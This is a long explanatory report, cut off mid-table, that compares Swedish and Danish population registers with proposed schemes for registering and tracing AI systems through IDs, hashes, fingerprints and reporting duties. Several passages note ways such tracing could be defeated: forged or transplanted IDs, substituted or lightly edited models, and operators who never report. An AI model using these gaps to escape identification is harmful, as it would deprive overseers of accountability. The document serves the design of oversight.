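# Population registers as a model for registering and tracing AI systems

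## What is a population register, and how does it keep track of people?

A population register is a continuously updated official list of a country's residents, with one record per person. Sweden, Denmark and several of their neighbours keep one. Each resident receives a lifelong number. The law requires hospitals, courts, municipalities and residents to report births, deaths, moves and changes of family status, so the list stays current without a door-to-door count. Tax offices, hospitals and banks use the same number to find the person in their own files.

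A state might register AI systems the way it registers people, by giving each one a number and a record. An investigator could then use the record to trace something a system did back to the people responsible for it. Whether this would work depends on what the designers of population registers could take for granted about people, and we can only see those assumptions by looking in detail at how the registers run.

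### Three kinds of civil registration

Civil registration is the compulsory, permanent recording of vital events such as births, deaths and marriages. Krogness, in *Numbered Individuals, Digital Traditions, and Individual Rights* (2011), draws on a 2008 European Commission report to distinguish three ways European states do this. In England, France and Greece, local offices record each event where it happens. If someone is born in one town and dies in another, the two records are held in different offices, and a clerk has to match names and dates to connect them. In Slovenia, Turkey and Switzerland, local offices also collect the data but forward them to a national register organised by person. In Sweden, Finland, Denmark and the three Baltic states, a central computer register gives every resident a unique number, such as Estonia's personal code, and officials attach data from many other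 registers to that number.

The countries in the last group all had fewer than 10 million inhabitants at the time, and the Commission's report suggested that such a register might cost too much in a larger state. Sweden has since passed that size and kept its register, which held 10,605,529 people at the end of 2025, according to *Nationell lägesbild över befolkningen* (2026), a population overview by Skatteverket, the Swedish tax agency. Politics may be a greater obstacle than cost, since Germany and Hungary have held individual numbering unconstitutional and Portugal's constitution forbids it.

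The history of Denmark's registers shows why an identification number is useful. From 1646 a royal edict required the Church to keep books of births, marriages and deaths in every parish. Pastors wrote the entries in date order, which made it hard to find a person by name. According to Krogness, the six most common names for men and women covered about 64 per cent of Danes in the 17th century, and the whole entry for a burial might read "the wife of Niels Nielsen". Some pastors kept a private card index so that they could check, for example, whether a man who claimed to be married was. In 1924 the municipalities began keeping card registers. They filed current residents by address and kept a second set of cards by name. When someone died or left, they moved that person's card to a third box. When a family moved, the old municipality sent the family's data to the new one. In 1968 the state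 put the whole population into one electronic register, the Central Person Register (CPR), and gave everyone a number in it.

### One life in the register

When Krogness described the Danish system around 2010, the midwife at a hospital birth logged on to a data system connected to the CPR office, which immediately issued the child a number. Mother and child got bracelets that carried the same data in print and in barcode. If the system was down, the midwife used a replacement number, whose first digit was six higher than the real one's would be, so that nobody mistook it for a permanent number. The midwife was the informant, the person or body legally required to report an event to the registrar. Parents also had to report the birth until a law of March 2010 removed that duty. If they failed to do so, the authorities could fine them and complete the registration using the midwife's report.

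Denmark records each birth in both the Church Book, which the Danish National Church still keeps, and the CPR, the national population register. Only the Church Book gives legal proof of a birth, a name or a death. Since December 2003, parishes have used an electronic Church Book that sends each entry directly to the CPR, and the parish registrar prints certificates from the same system. Soon after the birth, a health card arrives with the child's name, address, doctor and CPR number.

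After that, she has little to report. The law basically requires residents to notify the register when they move within Denmark, leave the country or come back. Almost everything else comes from the authority that made or witnessed the change. The parish or municipality reports her wedding, a court or government office reports her divorce, and the citizenship office reports any change of nationality. Krogness found the same division in the old card registers. The data that public institutions supplied were quite reliable, but the data on occupations were less so, because nobody had to report a new job and clerks updated the entry only when the person next moved.

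When a person dies in Denmark, somebody notifies the parish, the registrar enters the death in the Church Book, and the entry passes to the CPR, the national population register. Sweden relies on a doctor's death certificate, and under the rules of the early 1990s nobody could bury or cremate a body until the tax authority had also issued a certificate. The CPR keeps the records of people who die, emigrate or disappear, which is why it held data on about 8.4 million people in 2009, when Denmark had 5.5 million inhabitants. Krogness estimated that all of this data took up less than 50 gigabytes.

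### How one report updates many registers

When someone in Denmark moves house, they enter the new address once, on a website or at a municipal office. The Central Person Register (CPR) then sends it to the public bodies and private businesses that need it. In 2009 the municipalities recorded about 850,000 changes of address in the CPR, along with 25,000 changes of name and 60,000 to 70,000 births and deaths. A population register sends out many more notices than the changes it records. Around 1993 the Swedish system recorded roughly 3.5 million changes a year and sent out about 200 million notices, nearly 60 for every change.

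The population register can pass information to other offices because they all file each person under the same personal number. Nilsson (1979), who worked at the Swedish National Tax Board, described these links in *System of Identity Numbers in The Swedish Population Register*, when the data travelled on magnetic tape. The tax file used the personal number with a two-digit county code added. The armed forces gave conscripts a separate military number until 1953, then switched to the personal number. From 1973 the vehicle register held each car owner's number, so it also received changes of address. School committees received a continuous list of all children aged 7 to 15 and could see which of them were missing from class. Hospitals stamped the number on a metal plate that identified the patient at every test and X-ray.

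Records within the register are also linked to each other. In Nilsson's account, each spouse's record contained the other's number, a child's record contained the number of the head of the household, and everyone's record contained an identifier for the property where they lived. This let a clerk go from a person to a family or a building and back.

Such links have to be designed, and the Danes got theirs wrong at first. From 1968 to 1978, the CPR linked a married couple's children directly to the father's number only, and to the mother through her marriage to him. In 1978 the designers based the links on parentage instead of living together, so that a child's record refers to both parents wherever they live. The early CPR also kept no history. The commission behind it had considered past data unimportant, partly because storage was expensive, and a separate historical register had to be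 added in the 1970s. A register that holds only current data can't show who lived at an address two years ago.

### The Swedish number and its check digit

A Swedish personal identity number has ten digits. The first six give the date of birth, the next three (the birth number) distinguish people born on the same day, and the last is a check digit. Sweden introduced the number with nine digits in 1947 and added the check digit in 1967.

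In the sample number 811218-9876, the first six digits give the date of birth, 18 December 1981. The next three, 987, are the birth number, which is odd for men and even for women, so this holder is male. Before 1990 each county had its own block of birth numbers, so an older number can sometimes indicate where its holder was born. This one does not, because 987 is in a block reserved for the national tax authority. Newer birth numbers are drawn at random from a single national series. In the year the holder turns 100, a plus sign replaces the hyphen. Databases avoid ambiguity about the century by storing the full year, as in 198112189876.

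Skatteverket's 2007 leaflet *Personnummer* gives a fixed rule for calculating the check digit from the other nine digits. The nine digits are multiplied alternately by 2 and 1, and the digits of any two-digit product are added together, so 16 counts as 1 + 6.

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multiplier | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
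| Product | 16 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 14 |
| Digits added | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The bottom row adds up to 44. The check digit is 10 minus the last digit of that sum, so here it is 10 − 4 = 6. If the sum ends in 0, the check digit is 0. If a clerk swaps two digits and types 811218-8976, the sum becomes 43 and the check digit should be 7, so the computer rejects the number because it ends in 6. The method catches any single wrong digit, and any swap of two neighbouring digits except a 0 and a 9.

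The check only detects typing errors. Anyone can make up a number that passes, and only the register can show whether that number belongs to a person.

### Number, certificate and credential

A person's number, certificates and credentials are easily confused but have different purposes. The number refers to the person, so a tax clerk and a nurse who use it can be sure they mean the same one. A certificate proves that an event took place, as a Danish birth certificate does based on the Church Book. A credential is a digitally signed proof that its holder is entitled to use an identifier. It shows who is present, and an everyday example is logging in to a bank or a public office with an electronic ID.

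The Danish CPR number was never secret, and Danes have long been casual with it. Employers print it on pay slips, universities print it on diplomas, and an optician may ask for it. But some offices and shops treated knowledge of the number as proof of identity. A thief who had somebody's number could change the victim's postal address, order a credit card and collect the victim's mail. If the mail included a pay slip, that was sometimes enough to get a bank loan over the internet. The weakness was in how people used the number, and Krogness reports no case of an outsider hacking into the CPR itself.

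The usual Swedish electronic ID checks that the right device is in use and that somebody has entered the right code. Skatteverket points out that this does not fully establish that the right person is holding the device, and it wants to add a fingerprint or face check. The agency also wants to use biometrics to make sure that nobody gets into the register twice. It is already allowed to compare a newcomer's biometric data before registration. A government bill, planned to take effect on 1 December 2026, would let it store such data, generally for 15 years, but the agency argues for keeping them for the person's lifetime.

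### Where uniqueness breaks down

In principle each Swede has one number and each number has one Swede. Practice comes close to that, and the exceptions are instructive.

Some numbers have belonged to two people. Officials had reused a number in 15,887 known cases by January 2008, and Statistics Sweden's *Personnummer* (2016) puts the figure for 2015 at about 23,000. Usually an immigrant had received the number of somebody who had died, or one that another person had given up after a correction. The central list of assigned numbers omits registered residents who died before 1980, according to the 2007 leaflet, and this may partly explain the reuse. In the statistics, some people therefore appear to be active after their deaths, and some links between parents and children may be false. New cases have fallen from around 1,000 a year between 2009 and 2012 to around 100.

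Other people have had two numbers. Swedish records show about 83,000 changes of number up to 2015, including 1,354 in that year. The most common reason is that someone registered the wrong date of birth or the wrong sex, often at immigration. Among residents born in Sweden, 0.32 per cent had changed numbers, compared with 7.12 per cent of those born in Iran. The number contains both the date of birth and the sex, so correcting either one changes the number. The person then has to apply for new identity documents, according to *Personnummer*, Skatteverket's current guidance. Another register may still hold the old number, and a researcher following someone across decades needs a list of every number that person has had. A number that contained no personal facts would have prevented most of these problems.

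The same design choice made the numbers run short. Each date has 500 birth numbers for men and 499 for women, and Sweden uses about 150 for each sex on an ordinary date. But many immigrants arrived without recognised papers, and officials gave them 1 January or 1 July as a birthday. In January 2009 Regeringen's *Personnummer och samordningsnummer* (2009), the government bill on the shortage, listed eight birth dates with no numbers left for men and seventeen with fewer than 50. Sweden responded by letting officials use a nearby day of the same month in the number and keep the true date separately in the register. By 2016 about 6,700 people had a number that did not match their birthday.

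Denmark had run into the same shortage. In 2007 it stopped using the check digit to detect errors and used the position for more numbers, which raised the capacity tenfold and kept every birth date correct. Cakici, in *When Numbers Run Out* (2024), compares the two countries' solutions and asks who had to deal with the problems each one caused. Sweden's computer systems carried on as before, but individuals ran into trouble. Greek border officers stopped and questioned a Syrian citizen with a Swedish residence permit because the dates in his documents disagreed. In Denmark, software that still tested the old check digit rejected valid numbers, and people were still complaining about it fifteen years later. Cakici concludes that no technical change can remove the tension between describing individuals accurately and keeping the whole system consistent. This is convincing for numbers that contain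 a birth date, but the tension may be weaker for numbers that contain no information about a person, since they can't describe anyone inaccurately.

People who deal with Swedish authorities but do not live in the country can get a coordination number, which resembles the ordinary number except that 60 is added to the day of birth. In 2015, only about 60 per cent of new coordination numbers went to people who had proven their identity, and nobody told the agency when a holder left the country or died. Migrants who visit a clinic before they have a permanent number receive a temporary one from the clinic, and may collect several. *Monitoring the progress towards the elimination of hepatitis B and C*, a study of Swedish infection data, had to exclude these patients because their temporary numbers could not be linked to one another or to their later permanent number, which created a risk of counting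 the same infection twice.

The register also lacks some people who should be in it (under-coverage) and contains entries that should have been removed (over-coverage). Skatteverket estimates that at the end of 2025, at least 23,500 people in Sweden qualified for registration but were not registered, while at least 65,000 were still registered although they had moved abroad. Between 96,000 and 154,000 adults had the wrong address. The agency received 172,614 notices of suspected errors during the year and had the staff to investigate only a small part of them. It estimates that two to three per cent of the population is incorrectly registered. This is a good result for a system that depends on millions of people and offices to report changes, but the agency also finds that many of the errors are deliberate, because a false address can mean lower tax or a higher benefit, and criminals systematically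 use false entries.

### Four assumptions beneath the design

All of this machinery rests on four facts about human beings that no registrar has to establish.

A person has only one body. A midwife can put a bracelet on it, a border officer can compare it with a photograph, and it can be at only one address at a time. When officials suspect that one person has two identity numbers, or that two people share one, they can check the register against the body, which exists independently of the records.

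A person is born once, at a particular time and place, and almost always with a witness whom the law can make responsible for reporting the birth. This makes birth an obvious time to issue an identity number. Immigrants are an exception, because the registrar meets an adult whose birth was recorded by somebody else or not at all. A large share of duplicated, changed and mismatched numbers arise when immigrants are registered.

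A person also dies only once, and death leaves a body that a doctor can examine and someone must bury or cremate. The registrar can close the record permanently because the person will never need to be registered again. People who leave without telling anyone are harder to deal with, and they account for the 65,000 superfluous entries in the Swedish register.

A lifelong number works because its holder remains the same person from birth to death. A woman may change her name, address, nationality, spouse and occupation, but she is still the person who signed a contract twenty years ago, and the law holds her to it. Sweden deliberately breaks this continuity in its records only in extreme cases. Some 20 or 30 people under serious threat live with new names and numbers, and only the police can link these to the old ones.

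### The AI terms

Whether similar assumptions hold for AI depends on what is to be registered, because "an AI" can mean several things. A model is a trained AI program, defined by its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what it does). Anyone who has the weights can copy them as a file, and anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A version is a particular state of a model, with its own weights, that a developer releases or uses under a name. An AI system is a product built from one or more models together with instructions, tools and other software. A deployment is a particular operator's use of a model or system for a particular purpose, and each running copy is an instance. A bank's customer-service chatbot would be one deployment, which might run as hundreds of instances on a busy afternoon.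 An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, often on someone's behalf.

Developers also make models from other models. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a new one, and distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A model's lineage is the record of which models it came from and which of these methods were used.

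## What would count as one AI system, and what kind of number could it carry?

A registrar of AI systems would first have to decide what counts as one system, a question that never arises when registering people. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a customer false information about a loan. An investigator might ask about the model behind the chatbot, the version running that day, the product the bank bought, how the bank used it, the particular conversation, or the person the chatbot was acting for. Any of these could be the unit that gets one entry in the register, and the choice determines what investigators can learn from the register and how large it becomes.

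### Six possible units

An example with invented figures shows how quickly the entries multiply. Suppose people in one country use 1,000 models, each in ten versions. Companies build five systems on every version, each system has 20 deployments, and each deployment handles 1,000 conversations a day.

| Unit | Question an authority could answer | Entries in the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Who developed it? | 1,000 |
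| Version | Which weights were in use that day? | 10,000 |
| System | Who combined the model with instructions and tools? | 50,000 |
| Deployment | Who was using it, and for what? | 1 million |
| Instance | Which conversation or running copy was involved? | 1 billion a day |
| Operator's relation to an agent | For whom was the agent acting, and what had that person allowed? | At least one per task given to an agent |

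A register of models would be small, but it would miss much of what matters in an investigation. *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), points out that two deployments of the same weights have the same identity as models even if they behave differently. For example, one bank might instruct its chatbot to refuse all questions about investments, while another lets the same model trade shares. Only an entry for the system or the deployment would record that difference.

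A register that listed every instance would need billions of entries. One configured agent may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, many of them brief. Inside companies, machine identities already outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka's *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), and an analysis of 27 million such identities cited by Otsuka and colleagues found a ratio of 144 to 1. At those ratios, a company with 1,000 employees has between 80,000 and 144,000 machine identities to maintain. Most of these are not AI in any interesting sense, since the counts include ordinary software accounts and access keys.

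Unlike the other units, the operator's relation to an agent is a permission rather than a piece of software. An employee might give an agent permission to book a flight, and that permission would end once the flight was booked. If the agent hands part of the task to a second agent, the second agent's permission should be no broader than the first's. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard ready for general use that lets a service trace a permission through several agents back to the person who first gave it.

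Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two reasons for identifying AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity separates the agents from one another as actors with stable goals, so that the law can impose penalties on the agent itself. They argue that both will be necessary, because owners often can't foresee or supervise what their agents do. Thick identity is much harder to establish. If an agent starts seventeen copies of itself to work on one task, there may be one actor or eighteen, and it's unclear whether an agent remains the same after someone has replaced its weights, instructions and memory one by one. To avoid settling these questions directly, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AIs but owned by humans whose names are on record, which would have to sign each of its acts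 with a digital certificate.

Thin identity is enough if the aim is only to find the people responsible. The deployment looks like the best unit for that aim because it has one operator and one purpose. A register of deployments in the invented country would also be manageable, with about a tenth as many entries as the Swedish population register.

### Numbers for single conversations

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential paper, proposed a much smaller unit, the instance. It defined an instance as a context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) together with the user who started it. In practice this is roughly one chat session. It is not quite the same as a running copy of the software, since a single conversation can move between many chips and even between data centres.

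An ID in their design consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are information attached to it, such as a description of the system, a list of earlier incidents, or links to other instances. The identifier takes the form *system_identifier:instance_identifier*. All chats with the same system share the first half, and the second half is unique to each chat.

Chan and colleagues then worked through what the company running the system should do when something changes:

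- A new chat gets a new identifier.
- A saved chat that the user reloads keeps its old one, because its history may explain its later behaviour.
- If a user asks for a second answer to the same question and continues from both answers, the two branches get separate identifiers with links to their common ancestor.
- A composite made from several instances gets its own identifier, linked to those of its parts, which may go on running separately.
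- Fine-tuning changes the system half, and the new identifier links back to the old one.

The links are meant to help in cases like a telephone scam where one agent starts many others that each make calls. If every call record contains the caller's ID, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. This works only if each ID is genuine and belongs to the instance that presents it. Chan and colleagues identify three ways to cheat: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different instance. As defences, they suggest encrypted connections, digital signatures and existing methods for binding a record to a piece of content.

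The paper proposes a design and illustrates it with invented scenarios. It recommends only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make large payments or contact people. It also describes gaps in the design. A user can avoid the link between two chats by copying the text of the old one into the new one. If someone runs a model on their own hardware, there is no company to issue the ID, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

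Later proposals mostly identify the agent and its owner rather than the conversation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity", under which agents have unique, verifiable identifiers and time-limited credentials, and operators renew the verification when an agent or its underlying model changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent a persistent ID tied to a named person who oversees it. It also describes three ways this link can fail: several people may share the account through which the agent acts, an agent may serve many users without a log of who requested which task, or the organisation may never have linked the agent's ID to anyone. *TessIndex* (2026), a design for a registry of agents that do business, gives each agent several identifiers for different uses,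 a main identifier that connects them, and a link to an accountable owner. Each agent would have one record in a central database and another on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter.

### Assigned numbers, hashes and fingerprints

Whatever the unit, the register needs a way to refer to it. The Swedish personal number is an assigned identifier, meaning that a registrar issues it and it doesn't depend on the holder's body. Software also allows two kinds of identifier derived from the software itself. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A fingerprint is a measurable trait of a model's weights or behaviour that should stay nearly the same after small changes to the model.

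A common change called quantization shows how the three differ. According to *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), quantization compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, for example in 8 bits each instead of 32. This shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 28 gigabytes to about 7, and the model usually behaves much as before.

A toy model with three weights multiplies each of three inputs by its weight and adds the results. A toy hash multiplies the first decimal digit in the file by 1, the second by 2 and so on, adds the products, and keeps the last two digits of the sum. A toy fingerprint is the cosine similarity of two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction.

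| | Original file | Rounded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.7312, −0.2048, 0.5593 | 0.73, −0.20, 0.56 |
| Output for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 | 1.9995 | 2.01 |
| Assigned number | 24 | 24 |
| Toy hash | 56 | 80 |
| Similarity to the original | 1 | 0.99999 |

The rounded model gives almost the same output, but its hash is completely different from the old one. A real hash is far longer than two digits, so different files practically never get the same hash. If an inspector computes the hash of a bank's file and finds it in the register, the bank has exactly the registered file. If the hashes differ, the inspector only learns that the files are not identical. The bank may have rounded the weights, retrained the model, replaced it with another one, or saved the same weights in a different file format.

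The assigned number stays the same when the weights are rounded because it doesn't depend on the file's contents. For the same reason, it can't be used to verify the file. A dishonest operator could write "24" on any model, just as anyone can make up a Swedish personal number that passes the check-digit test. Detecting the fraud would require a trustworthy link between the number and the file. Otsuka and colleagues describe a design that provides such a link by putting a hash of the model into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This design has the same weakness as the hash, because rounding the weights would also invalidate the identity.

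*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours assigning agents decentralised identifiers, which their owners can generate cryptographically and which are unique without a central issuer. The paper distinguishes these from partial identifiers, which are attributes that narrow a search to a group of agents but not to a single one. Decentralised identifiers prevent two agents from sharing a number, but one agent can still have many. A population register has to prevent both, and Swedish officials had trouble doing so even with a central list.

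A fingerprint can recognise a rounded model that a hash would miss, but it can also produce false matches. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a common type of fingerprint that compares models' internal responses to the same 200 questions. Seven models, none derived from another, had similarity scores between 0.61 and 0.80. An established method treats two models as unrelated only if they score below 0.5, so it would not have identified any of these pairs as unrelated. One model in the Qwen family also scored higher against an unrelated model (0.685) than against the version of itself trained to follow instructions (0.674).

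Tang and colleagues propose a different fingerprint, based on how a model's internal response changes from one layer to the next. In their experiments it separated related from unrelated models and survived rounding and fine-tuning. Because it still matches after fine-tuning, a registrar can't use it to tell the versions apart, and it is better suited to testing whether one model descends from another. Developers can also implant a fingerprint, and the ones tested in *Prompt2Fingerprint* remained after quantization and, in most models, after further training.

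### A proposal that combines a hash with a readable code

*AI Identification* (2026), an article in the journal *Sustainability*, describes a complete registration scheme. The scheme gives each version of a model, meaning each stable set of weights, its own ID, along with a date, an owner and a product line. The article objects to the IDs of Chan and colleagues because a session number does not persist when somebody updates or redeploys the model. This objection is only partly fair, because their identifier also has a system half, which is the same in every session and changes only when the system or its underlying model does. But the company running the system assigns that half, and an inspector can't check it against the weights as one could check a hash.

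The scheme calls the weights themselves the model's fingerprint, which is a stricter use of the word than the usual one because it allows no variation. The developer first puts the weights, W, through a standard hash function called SHA-256, which produces a code of 64 characters. The developer then puts a company code in front of the result and hashes the whole again:

H = SHA-256(W)

AI-ID = SHA-256(company code ∥ H)

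The symbol ∥ means the two pieces are joined end to end. Nobody can work out the model's weights from either code, so the developer does not have to reveal the weights to the registrar. The second step gives each company its own set of IDs, so two companies that register the same open-weight file get unrelated AI-IDs. Somebody who compares only those IDs can't tell that the model is the same.

People would use a second, readable code. The article's example for OpenAI's GPT-4o is US-0000000A-GPT-4O-20250613-3F7X-K9. Its parts are the country, an owner number, the model family, the version, the date of registration or issue, four characters derived from the hash, and a checksum that catches typing errors. Sweden's number also contains facts about its holder, and this caused trouble there. If a company registers a model under the wrong date, or sells it to a firm in another country, the registrar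 has to change the code or leave it incorrect. Two letters or digits also allow only 1,296 version codes in a family, which a developer that fine-tunes a model for each customer might use up.

The registrar checks the application and issues a signed credential, and both codes go into a ledger where entries can be added but not secretly changed. In the article's preferred design, the ledger is a blockchain run by approved organisations. Each entry starts with the status U, for undecided. After testing, it becomes P for pass or F for fail, and X marks a retired model. In regulated fields, a developer would need a P before deploying the model.

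At later checkpoints, the operator would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that one knows something without revealing it, to prove that it has the registered model. The proof is supposed to show that the operator has weights that produce the registered hash. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which rules out computing the hash inside the proof because current tools can handle at most about 10 to 50 million weights and large models have billions. A proof that skips the weights would show only that the operator knows a code, which it could know while running a different model.

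Because developers often adjust their models, the scheme also includes a similarity score, the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance. To compare two files, a program reads each one from the beginning, repeatedly cutting off the shortest piece it has not yet seen in that file, and then compares the two sets of pieces. The text ABAABB breaks into A, B, AA and BB, while ABAABA breaks into A, B, AA and BA. Three of the five different pieces occur in both texts, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Identical files have a distance of 0, and files with no piece in common have a distance of 1. If the score for an updated model exceeds a threshold, the developer has to register it again.

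The article leaves the thresholds to regulators and gives no figures. According to the article, rounding, compression and a change of file format all affect the score even when the model behaves much as before, so the toy model above might have to be registered again. The opposite error also seems possible, since someone could change what a model does by editing a few carefully chosen weights and leaving nearly all of the file as it was. An update small enough to pass the similarity test also still changes the hash H, so the operator could no longer prove a match with the original entry.

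Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole, as the article acknowledges. SHA-256 is widely used, and earlier research has shown that the similarity score works on other kinds of large files. The article leaves it to future experiments to measure how long the proofs take, how much computation it takes to hash very large models, and how the score responds to rounding, pruning (removing less important weights) and fine-tuning.

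### Passports for medical AI

*AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a more modest system that health care researchers have built. It consists of a digital record of how a medical model was developed and a program that fills in most of that record automatically. The program records the data, software and settings used at each stage and gives the experiment and the model their own IDs. It also computes a hash of every script, dataset and output using MD5, an older method.

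The team used the program while developing a model that outlines suspected tumours in prostate scans, within a European project that had collected data from more than 14,300 patients. This showed that the record-keeping works in a real project, but not that a hospital could detect a substituted model. The passport does not yet include monitoring of models in use. MD5 is also a weak choice for detecting substitution, because although it protects against accidental mix-ups, an attacker can deliberately construct two different files with the same code.

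*Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar passport for heart failure tools. Its database has separate records for the model, each deployment of it, and the hardware and software each deployment runs on. A log shows who changed which record and when. A general register would need the same separation, since different operators may run thousands of deployments of one model.

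### A number with five fields

A single number could cover several of these units if it had a field for each. Suppose the conversation in which the customer asked the bank's chatbot about a loan has the number 3107-24-06-58213-000417. Developer 3107 made model 24, the bank uses version 06, its customer-service chatbot is deployment 58213, and the conversation is 000417. The registrar would assign the first four fields. The bank would number the conversations itself and keep the list, as the companies in Chan and colleagues' design do, so the central register would not have to hold billions of instances.

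The table shows what happens to this number in five situations, each starting from the original. Bold type marks the fields that change.

| Situation | Developer | Model | Version | Deployment | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer opens a chat | 3107 | 24 | 06 | 58213 | **000418** |
| The bank uses the same version in a new chatbot for mortgage advice | 3107 | 24 | 06 | **58377** | **000001** |
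| The developer retrains the model and the bank switches to the new version | 3107 | 24 | **07** | 58213 | **000418** |
| The developer releases a rounded copy and the bank switches to it | 3107 | 24 | **07** | 58213 | **000418** |
| The bank fine-tunes the model itself and uses the result | **4450** | **01** | **01** | 58213 | **000418** |

The deployment number comes from a separate series and stays the same when the bank changes models, so an investigator can follow the chatbot through several versions. When the bank fine-tunes the model, the bank becomes a developer with its own number, 4450. The new entry has to link to 3107-24-06, because the new number alone doesn't show where the model came from.

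Retraining a model and rounding its weights lead to the same new version number, although retraining may change the model's behaviour a great deal and rounding very little. Each version's entry therefore has to describe the change and include the new file's hash. A registrar could instead keep a rounded copy under version 06 and list both hashes there. This would use fewer numbers, but somebody would have to check that the developer had only rounded the weights.

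The five fields work for a chatbot that uses one model. An agent that uses three models from three developers would need three sets of developer, model and version fields, so it would be simpler to list the models in the deployment's entry and leave them out of the number. The number has no field for the permission under which an agent acts, because that can change with every task. The agent would have to present the permission separately, in a credential signed by the person or company that gave it.

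## Which events would have to be reported, and by whom?

A registrar can give a model a number and keep its entry current only if somebody reports that the model exists and what has happened to it since. Civil registrars, who also depend on reports, hear about some events almost every time and regularly miss others. Much of the difference comes from who has to report and what that person gains by reporting.

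### Why registrars hear about births

In Sweden, as in Denmark, the hospital or midwife normally reports a birth. Inera's *Birth Report Service API Documentation* describes an interface that software can use to send the report to the tax agency. Parents who have a baby at home without a midwife must report it within a month. According to Skatteverket's *Nybliven förälder*, they have to visit a service office with the baby, their identity documents and a certificate from someone such as a doctor.

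In its guidelines for drafting registration laws, the UN Statistics Division recommends that the law make exactly one person primarily responsible for each report and list substitutes in order. For a birth, the list starts with the head of the hospital or, outside a hospital, the birth attendant. The mother, the father, the mother's nearest relative and any other adult who knows the facts follow in that order.

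Hospitals make good informants because they learn of the birth immediately, have already recorded most of the details and gain nothing by hiding it. Parents may be exhausted or live far from the registration office, and some see no use for a certificate until the child starts school. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *The health sector in civil registration* adds that an agency can supervise a limited number of hospitals much more easily than a whole population. It describes an unnamed Asian country that leaves the reporting to families, where only about 75 per cent of births and 30 per cent of deaths are registered within a year. Jamaica put registration officers in its hospitals so that mothers could register their babies before going home. The share of births registered within three months rose from 90 per cent in 2005 to 99.7 per cent in 2017, although we can't tell from these two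 figures how much of the rise came from the programme.

New Zealand collects two reports of each birth. The hospital, doctor or midwife sends the registrar a notice, and the parents send a declaration. The registrar matches them to find declarations with no notice, which may be fraudulent, and notices with no declaration, which suggest that a child is missing from the register. In the Cook Islands' similar system, the hospital has 48 hours to send its notice and the parents have 14 days to send their declaration.

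Elsewhere, parents often have between 14 and 30 days to report a birth. Deadlines for deaths are shorter, at around three days according to Global Health Advocacy Incubator's *Registration of Birth and Death* (2022). The UN Statistics Division advises against punishing people who miss these deadlines, because a parent who fears a fine may not register the birth or may give a false date. It would reserve criminal penalties for fraud.

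Benefits seem to work better than fines at getting people to register. Under cash programmes in India and Zimbabwe that required families to register their children, registration rose by 14.6 and 16.4 per cent compared with control groups. Sweden makes registration a condition for child benefit and sickness benefit, according to ACE Project's *The Civil Registry*. Many relatives need proof that a death has been registered before they can bury the body or claim a pension. Where such incentives and hospital reports are missing, a legal duty achieves much less. UNICEF (2024) counted 150 million children under five with unregistered births, about two in ten worldwide.

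### Why registrars miss departures

People who move to Sweden need an identity number to open a bank account or get a mobile phone, so few of them stay outside the register for long. People who leave gain almost nothing by reporting it. *Population registers in different countries* (van der Graaf, Boog and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 36 countries, reports that superfluous entries typically arise when migrants leave without telling anyone.

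Since July 2018, anyone in Sweden who deliberately fails to report a move abroad has risked a fine or up to six months in prison (Glimmerbeck and Ekelund, 2018, *New penalty provisions for breach of public records regulations*). Even so, at the end of 2025 at least 65,000 people who had moved abroad were still registered, making up about 0.6 per cent of all entries, while residents missing from the register amounted to only about 0.2 per cent.

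Registrars can also look for signs that a person is still in the country. Santos, Mussino and colleagues (2024), in *Using population register data and capture-recapture models to estimate over-coverage in Sweden*, took a 5 per cent sample of the roughly 1.08 million foreign-born adults who first arrived between 2003 and 2015. They checked whether each person appeared in other records in a given year, for example by earning money, studying, marrying or moving house. People who appeared in no records for three or four years in a row had almost certainly left, but those missing for a single year were often still in Sweden. One woman from Eastern Europe appeared in no records in 2008 but reappeared later. A simple rule would have counted her as gone that year, but their statistical model gave an 83 per cent chance that she was in Sweden.

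Santos and colleagues assumed that practically every death in Sweden is recorded in the register, so they attributed most of the entries that should not be there to unreported emigration. The closest equivalent for an AI register is a chatbot that its operator switches off without reporting it.

### The events in an AI register

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers for the most capable models. Developers would register each model before deploying it publicly, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. This is a good basis, but a register meant to trace harm would need to cover more events. The table sketches nine, with deadlines borrowed partly from civil registration. Some countries already impose a few duties of this kind, but none requires the whole list.

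| Event | What triggers the report | Who reports | Deadline | Document issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | The chips stop after a training run above a set size | Developer, plus a notice from the cloud provider | 14 days; 48 hours for the notice | Model and version number |
| First internal use | Staff start using the model for anything except testing it | Developer | Before use | Certificate for internal use only |
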